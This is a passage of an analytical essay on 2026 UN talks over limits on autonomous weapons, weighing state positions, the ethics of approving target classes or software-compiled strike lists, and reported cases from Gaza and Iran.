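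Sri Lanka opposed the word "indirectly" altogether because it would let machines attack without real-time supervision. China, by contrast, seems to have moved towards requiring less human control. In a 2022 working paper, it described acceptable autonomous weapons as ones that people can suspend at any time. On 1 September 2026, it asked only that developers include suitable means of deactivation and self-destruction "as needed".

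Türkiye asked the chair to restore an earlier sentence saying that control need not be constant and direct. According to the UN transcript, Türkiye stated for the record on 4 September that it understands the text this way. It added that weapons may perform autonomous functions within mission settings that a human has already authorized. Other states did not adopt this statement, but it indicates how Türkiye will read the limits.

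### Who sets the limits

Russia told the preparatory committee in September 2026 that its position on regulation had not changed and that each state should choose the "specific forms and methods" of control over its weapons, according to the United Nations transcript. In a 2024 working paper, it had argued that the expert group must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests, according to JURIST.

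Russia proposed deleting the words "those responsible for the use of LAWS" from the paragraph on limits and saying instead that the scale of the operation, types of targets, duration and geographical scope "can be limited". With these edits, nobody in particular would have to limit them. China made a similar argument about the chain of command, saying that what counts as "responsible" and which legal obligations apply are internal affairs, so no uniform standard is possible.

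The United States also disliked the wording about those responsible for use, but because it thought the wording too narrow. The people who can limit a weapon's effects may not be the ones who use it. An engineer may set the largest area that the software accepts, and a general may set a smaller one for every unit in a region, before a crew chooses the area for one attack. A rule addressed only to the crew would not cover the first two decisions. But when many people share the task, each may assume that somebody else has set the limit that matters.

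Pakistan wanted the text to rule out the weapon itself setting these limits. It told the United Nations meeting that humans limit the area and duration, set the target profile and keep the ability to deactivate the weapon. Portugal had said that morning that control must be human, and the United Kingdom replied that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls a state may need.

Even the ICRC proposed no numerical thresholds, so states disagreed less about figures than about whether any common standard should govern the choice of limits. Austria warned the preparatory committee that a "myriad of national approaches" could undermine international law. Sri Lanka thought armed forces would use the reference to operational context to justify weaker control. Under Russia's approach, another government could object that a particular attack violated IHL, but not that the attacker had failed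 to set a cut-off time.

The final revisions partly accommodated states that wanted discretion. The United Nations transcript for 3 September records the chair saying that he had amended several paragraphs near the limits to reflect differences in national obligations, and had cut one back so that it no longer interfered in internal matters. He did not describe a similar change to the limits themselves.

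### Whether the limits should be binding

A text can use mandatory language without being a treaty. Belgium and Ireland wanted compulsory measures in the expert group's report, but France reminded the group that the report was not a treaty and could not become one under the existing mandate. A treaty can also leave states much discretion, as the rule on anti-vehicle mines does with the words "to the extent feasible". So the states that wanted compulsory measures in September were not exactly the same states that wanted binding law.

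States proposed treaties well before the rolling text. In 2023 several states, mostly Latin American, submitted a draft of a sixth CCW protocol, and Pakistan separately proposed a legal instrument. Latin American states have since accepted softer terms but still seek a treaty. Peru, for example, told the CCW's expert group in September 2026 that it had long supported "meaningful human control" but could now accept "control and human judgment", provided that humans, not the system, exercised the control.

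In September 2025, Brazil delivered a joint statement for 42 countries. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) quotes it as calling the rolling text a "sufficient basis for negotiations" and saying the countries were ready to negotiate within the CCW. The quoted passages refer to "an instrument" without specifying that it must be legally binding. A year later, Bangladesh aligned itself with a group statement that called for immediate negotiations on a legally binding instrument.

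Türkiye took the opposite position before the adoption, saying that the group's work should be neither a step towards a binding instrument nor the basis for one. Russia told the preparatory committee that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions or prohibitions, and that autonomous weapons could reduce war's harm to civilians. The argument about civilians supports allowing accurate weapons more than it supports leaving them without limits, because a commander can still use the more accurate weapon within a geographic boundary or time limit.

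### The alignment in November 2026

At the Review Conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that sought a binding CCW protocol. JURIST reports that the United States favoured voluntary, non-binding norms, while Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing IHL already covers the weapons. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) also lists Israel among the opponents, whose resistance left open whether future measures would be legally binding. *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), an AFP report in The New Indian Express, says that a majority favoured a binding agreement but that countries with the technology were reluctant.

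The size of that majority depends on the question. Automated Decision Research, which monitors state positions for Stop Killer Robots, started from the 42 countries of the 2025 statement and by 4 September 2026 had counted more than 70 that supported the expert group's elements as a basis for negotiations. Three days later, Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reported 76 states in favour of moving to negotiations, 70 of them CCW parties.

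The figure of 98 came from the middle of the November conference. Stop Killer Robots' headline, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, presents all 98 as supporters, but JURIST describes them as states "supporting or open to negotiating" such an instrument. Being open to negotiating is a weaker commitment than support. The later count may therefore have used a looser test, so the rise from 76 to 98 does not show that 22 governments changed their minds in two months. The organizations that did the counting also campaign for a treaty, though others can check their totals against public statements.

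These totals don't measure support for any particular limit. Mexico helped lead the push for a protocol but wanted flexibility on the number of engagements. New Zealand, which also helped lead the push, was willing to consider the chair's weaker phrase "control and human judgment" as part of a package. A treaty conference would have to settle the same disputes over verbs, timing and national discretion.

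The number of CCW parties that favour negotiations could matter more than the total number of states that do. In August, Stop Killer Robots pointed out that if states could not agree on a mandate by consensus, they could make a formal proposal under the convention. Article 8 provides for a conference on an additional protocol if a majority of the parties, and at least eighteen, agree to hold one. With 128 parties, a majority is 65. The 70 parties that Human Rights Watch reported would be enough, but only if nearly all of them were willing to bypass the consensus rule that has governed the talks. A statement in favour of negotiations does not commit them to that. The conference would also have to adopt a protocol in the same manner as the original convention, which states adopted by consensus in 1980.

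## Whether the limits make batch authorization acceptable

Most of the disagreements in Geneva concern how firmly a text should require the limits. A state that made every limit compulsory would still have to decide whether one officer may authorize forty strikes at once. The usual objection is that forty separate approvals would be more careful. Whether they would be depends on how often a second look just before each strike would change the officer's decision. A single approval in advance loses little if that would almost never happen, but it omits an important check if it would happen often.

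Separate approvals can be careless too. An officer who spends twenty seconds on each of forty targets reviews them all in under fifteen minutes. Staff who spend a day studying an empty stretch of sea before approving a target class may have thought more carefully about each strike that could follow.

### Approving a target class

#### The case for relying on limits

Some military lawyers think that limits set by a human beforehand can be enough. Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, who both served as lawyers in the US armed forces, made a well-known version of the argument in *Out of the Loop* (2013). They argue that a person decides how to program an autonomous weapon and whether to send it into a particular area, so human judgement comes before the strike even if nobody controls the engagement. They add that even a weapon that could not tell civilians from soldiers might be lawful in an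 area with no civilians, such as a remote desert or a part of the high seas far from shipping routes.

In a 2016 essay on taking "the man out of the loop", Geoffrey Corn, a law professor and former US Army lawyer, compared autonomous weapons to subordinates. Commanders don't approve every shot a soldier fires. They rely on training to make lawful conduct likely, and Corn argued that development and testing would have to give them similar confidence in a weapon.

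Planners also have time to consult a lawyer, compare several sources of intelligence and redraw a boundary that comes too close to a village, while an operator at a screen with seconds left can do little except approve or refuse. Under IHL, commanders are judged by what they could reasonably foresee, and no rule sets how many decisions they must make. Tight limits reduce what they have to foresee. On this view, approving a class of targets can be as careful as approving each one separately, and sometimes more careful. Türkiye's reading of the expert group's text, in the UN transcript of 4 September 2026, comes close to this position.

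The ICRC replies that instructions issued before an attack are not sufficient precautions on their own, because the duty to cancel or suspend an unlawful attack continues after launch. Supporters of the first view can answer that this duty requires only what is feasible, and that a short operation leaves little time for anything to change. This answer is convincing for a strike window of ten minutes but weak for one of six hours.

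Corn's comparison has a different weakness. A trained soldier who sees apartments beside a radar can hold fire, but a munition that only recognizes radars cannot, and testing how well it recognizes radars would not reveal the problem. The desert and the high seas are the strongest examples, but they are convincing mainly because no civilians are there. Limits on target types, time, area and number of engagements do not guarantee that, so the case for relying on them in these places also depends on civilians being absent.

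#### What the ICRC would add

The ICRC includes that condition among its proposals. It regards the limits as necessary but also wants human supervision, a ban on targeting people and weapons with predictable effects.

The ICRC argues that limits help a commander foresee strikes only if the weapon behaves as the commander expects. It calls using a weapon whose output nobody can understand, predict or explain "tantamount to blind firing". A half-hour limit would shorten the blind firing, but the commander still could not foresee the strikes. The ICRC is particularly concerned about machine-learning software that changes after activation, because the version selecting the targets would differ from the one the commander approved.

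Critics can object that demanding an explanation is too strict, because thousands of realistic tests could justify confidence in a neural network even if engineers cannot explain how it recognizes a tank. The ICRC partly accommodates this objection by asking that users be able to predict effects "with a reasonable degree of certainty". But it also expects them to understand the sensors, the target profile and the risk of error, which might not be possible with an opaque weapon, even a well-tested one. There is a good military reason to want that understanding, since tests can measure errors under known conditions but an enemy will look for conditions that the testers did not try.

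Supervision lets a person respond when the facts change, such as when a school bus drives into the search area. But armies want autonomous weapons partly for places where jamming makes supervision impossible. In those places the ICRC would accept an automatic mechanism, which does not react to a school bus. For an unsupervised weapon aimed at objects, the ICRC's position is therefore closer to the first view than it appears. The main remaining differences are that the ICRC would confine the weapon to places without civilians and require its effects to be predictable.

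#### The dignity argument

Other opponents hold that no limit makes it acceptable to kill people by matching them to a profile. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) calls anti-personnel autonomous weapons an ethical as well as a legal issue and says states must prohibit them. It warns that the Geneva talks have focused so much on legal compliance that they risk playing down the wider importance of human control.

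The best-known ethical objection is based on human dignity. Christof Heyns, then the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, raised it in a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council, and philosophers and campaigners have developed it since. In outline:

1. A person's life has a value that others must consider before they take it.
2. Only someone who understands what death means, and who could decide to spare the person, can give it that consideration.
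3. A weapon that matches sensor readings to a profile cannot do so, and a commander who approved "enemy soldiers" as a target class did not know that this person was there.
4. Nobody therefore considered the person's life, so the killing wrongs the victim even if the victim was a lawful target.

Heyns asked whether letting machines decide whom to kill might be inherently wrong even if it saved lives overall. In *Ethics and Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2018), the ICRC likewise argued that how a decision to kill is made matters, as well as the result. If they are right, tighter limits do not solve the problem. Cutting an operation from six hours to thirty minutes may reduce the number of people killed this way, but machines would still be deciding whom to kill.

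The main objection is that anonymous killing has long been part of war. An artillery crew that shells a trench does not know who is in it. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, pointed out in a 2016 article on the ethics of robotic warfare that many ordinary battlefield deaths involve little dignity. Defenders of the argument can reply that somebody judged the people in that trench to be fighting at that moment. But a commander who lets a weapon strike anyone in the same trench for the next five minutes has made almost the same judgement. Either very tight limits can sometimes satisfy the second step, or much ordinary artillery fire violates dignity too, which is a serious problem for the claim that no limit could ever be enough.

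Another objection is that a more accurate weapon would spare people who would otherwise die. A defender can reply that sparing a civilian does not excuse the way the weapon kills a soldier. The dispute is then about whether the way a decision is made can wrong someone whom the enemy could lawfully have killed anyway, which evidence about accuracy cannot settle.

The argument also does not fully fit the proposed ban, which would still allow a munition to strike a tank with its crew inside. The commander would know no more about the crew than about soldiers on foot, though supporters of the ban can reply that the weapon aims at the tank and the crew die because it is destroyed. Amanda Sharkey, a computer scientist who is critical of autonomous weapons, concluded in a 2019 paper that opponents should not rely on the dignity argument alone.

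A person's legal status can change within seconds, so a check just before the strike could easily change the decision, and limits on time and area are too coarse to replace that check. When the targets are people, approving a whole class of targets within these limits is therefore not as careful as approving each strike separately, even for someone who rejects the dignity argument. This also applies to a fenced garrison, although that is where a total ban is hardest to defend.

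### Approving a list that software compiled

The main risk with a fixed list is that some entries were wrong before anyone launched a weapon. The limits can restrict what happens after approval, but they do not prevent mistaken nominations. The weapons that carry out the strikes may also fall outside the expert group's definition, in which case the limits would not apply unless an army adopted them voluntarily.

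Suppose software nominates forty targets, each with a 95% chance of being correct, and the errors are independent.

Expected wrong entries = 40 × 0.05 = 2

Chance that all forty are correct = 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 13%

The list has an 87% chance of containing at least one wrong entry, even though an officer might reasonably feel confident about any single entry. The next table compares a cap on engagements with a review that catches four out of five wrong entries and removes no correct ones.

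| | Expected wrong strikes | Chance of no wrong strike |
|---|---|---|
| All forty strikes, no review | 2 | 13% |
| First ten strikes only, no review | 0.5 | 60% |
| All forty strikes in four batches of ten, no review | 2 | 13% |
| All forty strikes after the review | 0.4 | 67% |

A cap of ten reduces the harm if the attack stops there. If the approval can be renewed, the cap's value depends on what people do during the pauses between batches. An officer who renews it three times without learning anything from the earlier strikes has only delayed the attack. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, as saying that the biggest risk is whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards".

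The review does more to prevent mistakes, but the figure of four out of five is invented, and real reviewers may do worse. According to the newsletter Tech Brew, US military testing as of 2024 found that human analysts identified objects correctly about 84% of the time, while the Maven targeting software managed about 60%. Those old results cover recognizing objects, such as telling a truck from a tree, and don't measure how well either could judge whether a building is a military objective.

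An expiry time helps with a different kind of error, in which an entry is correct when approved but later goes out of date. Suppose all forty entries are correct on the day of approval, but each building has a 1% chance per day of losing its military use. After a week, an average of 2.7 entries will be out of date, compared with 0.4 after one day. Expiry after a day would therefore prevent most of these errors. It would not help if a building was already a school when the software nominated it.

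A limit on target types helps only if the wrong entries on a target list look different from the right ones. If an approval covers only missile launchers, a reviewer or a weapon's seeker may detect that one entry is a bus. But a command post in an office block looks like any other office block, so if the software labels an ordinary office block as a command post, the limit does not exclude it.

The calculation changes if the errors share a cause. Suppose all forty entries come from one database, which has a 95% chance of being current and a 5% chance of being completely out of date. The expected number of wrong entries is still two, but the list contains either no errors or forty. A cap is more useful here because results from the first few strikes could expose the fault before the rest go ahead. Checking a few entries before the attack would be better still. If the errors are independent,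 a sample can show roughly how many entries are wrong but not which ones.

### Reports from Gaza and Iran

The distinction between an average error rate and a particular error is central to the reports about Lavender, software that Israel used in Gaza to identify suspected militants. According to anonymous intelligence sources cited by Ynetnews, an Israeli unit checked a random sample of Lavender's output and judged it 90% accurate, after which the military approved the software for extensive use. If each person on a list of forty had an independent 90% chance of being correctly identified, the list would contain four errors on average and would have a 1.5% chance of containing none.

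Longreads' *Lavender the AI Machine Directing Israel's Bombing Spree in Gaza* (2024) quotes Yuval Abraham's investigation for +972 Magazine. He reported that, early in the war, the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists without thoroughly checking the reasons or the underlying intelligence. One source described spending about twenty seconds on each person, mainly to confirm that the target was male.

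The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) dispute this account. They say analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal definitions, according to The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza*. They also told the Guardian that they strike only military targets and operatives and follow the rules on proportionality and precautions. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) finds the two accounts partly compatible and treats the vetting after the software's first selection as the decisive issue. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* notes that outsiders cannot fully test either account without access to the Israeli systems.

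If Abraham's sources are right, the officer still made a separate decision about each person, but with little chance to catch a mistake. A cut-off time or a search area for the munition would not have improved that decision, though a cap could have reduced the number of people at risk. The dignity argument would also apply to such lists, since a twenty-second check of someone's sex hardly counts as considering their life. The proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people would not cover the lists if a person chose each target and the weapon only carried out the strike.

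The evidence from Iran is less direct. O'Connor reports that US and Israeli forces, with help from the Maven Smart System, struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in February 2026 and 13,000 within a month. The first day's rate averages about one strike every 86 seconds, but this is not the time officers spent on each target, because several staffs can work at once and may have prepared targets before the war. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that operators have very little time for review. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) found it unclear in March how far the military was relying on Maven. These accounts do not establish that commanders approved Maven's target nominations in bulk.

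On the first day, a strike on a primary school in the city of Minab killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November, and the role of AI is in dispute. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) cites former officials and other sources who said people were responsible. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the site. Both accounts could be true, because a person may approve a wrong target that software recommended.

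In Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, CNN's sources said that the military believed the site was an Iranian naval base, and that senior commanders had bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence for the sake of "expediency". According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), the intelligence was years old and the warnings were built into the platform staff used to prepare targets.

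If this account is correct, a rule that allowed strikes only on military bases would not have protected the school, because the military had listed the site as a base. An expiry time that started at approval would not have helped either. One that started at the last verification might have, but only if it blocked the strike, since there was already a warning that commanders could bypass. Cohen's sources also said that a standard review of the full intelligence on the strike still had not begun by early July, although a US official replied that a separate investigation had replaced it.

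US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026). Using software to look for contradictions in a target file makes sense if the software draws on newer or independent information, but it may only confirm the original mistake if it relies on the same outdated database.

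### Three authorizations compared

The table applies four premises of a lawful advance approval to three invented orders. The first lets munitions strike military radars in an area of open sea for thirty minutes. The second lets them strike military vehicles in a valley for six hours. The third approves a list of forty city buildings that software nominated, and crews may strike them at any time within a week.

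| Premise | Radars at sea, 30 minutes | Vehicles in a valley, six hours | Forty buildings in a city, one week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every target will be a military objective | Holds if only military radars match the profile | Fails if civilian vehicles may match | Holds only if people have checked every entry |
| The commander can foresee civilian harm | Holds away from coasts and shipping routes | Fails near roads, farms and villages | Can hold if staff assess each building |
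| The facts will stay the same until the strike | Holds if nearby waters are clear | Fails without new checks | Fails without new checks |
| People can stop a strike if the facts change | Holds with a working link; otherwise the short window reduces the risk | Holds only with a link and close supervision | Holds until launch |

The order at sea comes closest to meeting all four. If the crew has confirmed that there is no civilian shipping in the search area or within 15 kilometres of it, no ship travelling at 30 kilometres an hour can arrive before the half-hour window closes. Fast ferries and aircraft would need a wider margin. Warships carry their radars with them, so the crew does not have to worry that a target radar will be next to civilian housing. A second look would rarely change the decision, and the class approval is acceptable if the munition has performed reliably in realistic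 tests. Someone who extends the dignity argument to sailors aboard the warships would still object.

The order for the valley is not acceptable as written. The ICRC gives a similar example of an indiscriminate attack, in which a user activates a weapon against military troop carriers although civilian vehicles in the area could reasonably be expected to trigger it. Traffic may also change over six hours in ways that nobody anticipated at launch. A cap of five engagements would limit the damage but would not make any of the vehicles a lawful target.

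The commander could improve the order by allowing strikes only on tanks, excluding the road and villages, and dividing the six hours into half-hour windows that each open only after a new check. Each window might then be nearly as easy to judge as the operation at sea. But the commander would make as many as twelve decisions, so the limits would have made the operation more acceptable partly by dividing up the batch.

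The buildings do not move, so staff can examine each one, estimate who lives nearby and choose a suitable weapon. Crews can also cancel any strike before launch. In these respects, a fixed list allows more care than a target class. But the order does not ensure that anyone has taken this care, or that Monday's information will still be true on Sunday. The ICRC rejects sweeping or anticipatory classification of objects as military objectives, with a partial exception for objects that are military by nature. It cites an International Law Association study group, which warned that such classification would negate the duty to "continually validate" a proposed target.

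Approving the whole list at once could be acceptable if a person had examined the evidence for each building, and if every entry lapsed unless someone confirmed it again shortly before the strike. The commander would also need reports from the first strikes in time to suspend the others. Monday's approval would then settle which buildings the army intended to attack, and someone would still decide separately whether to strike each one.
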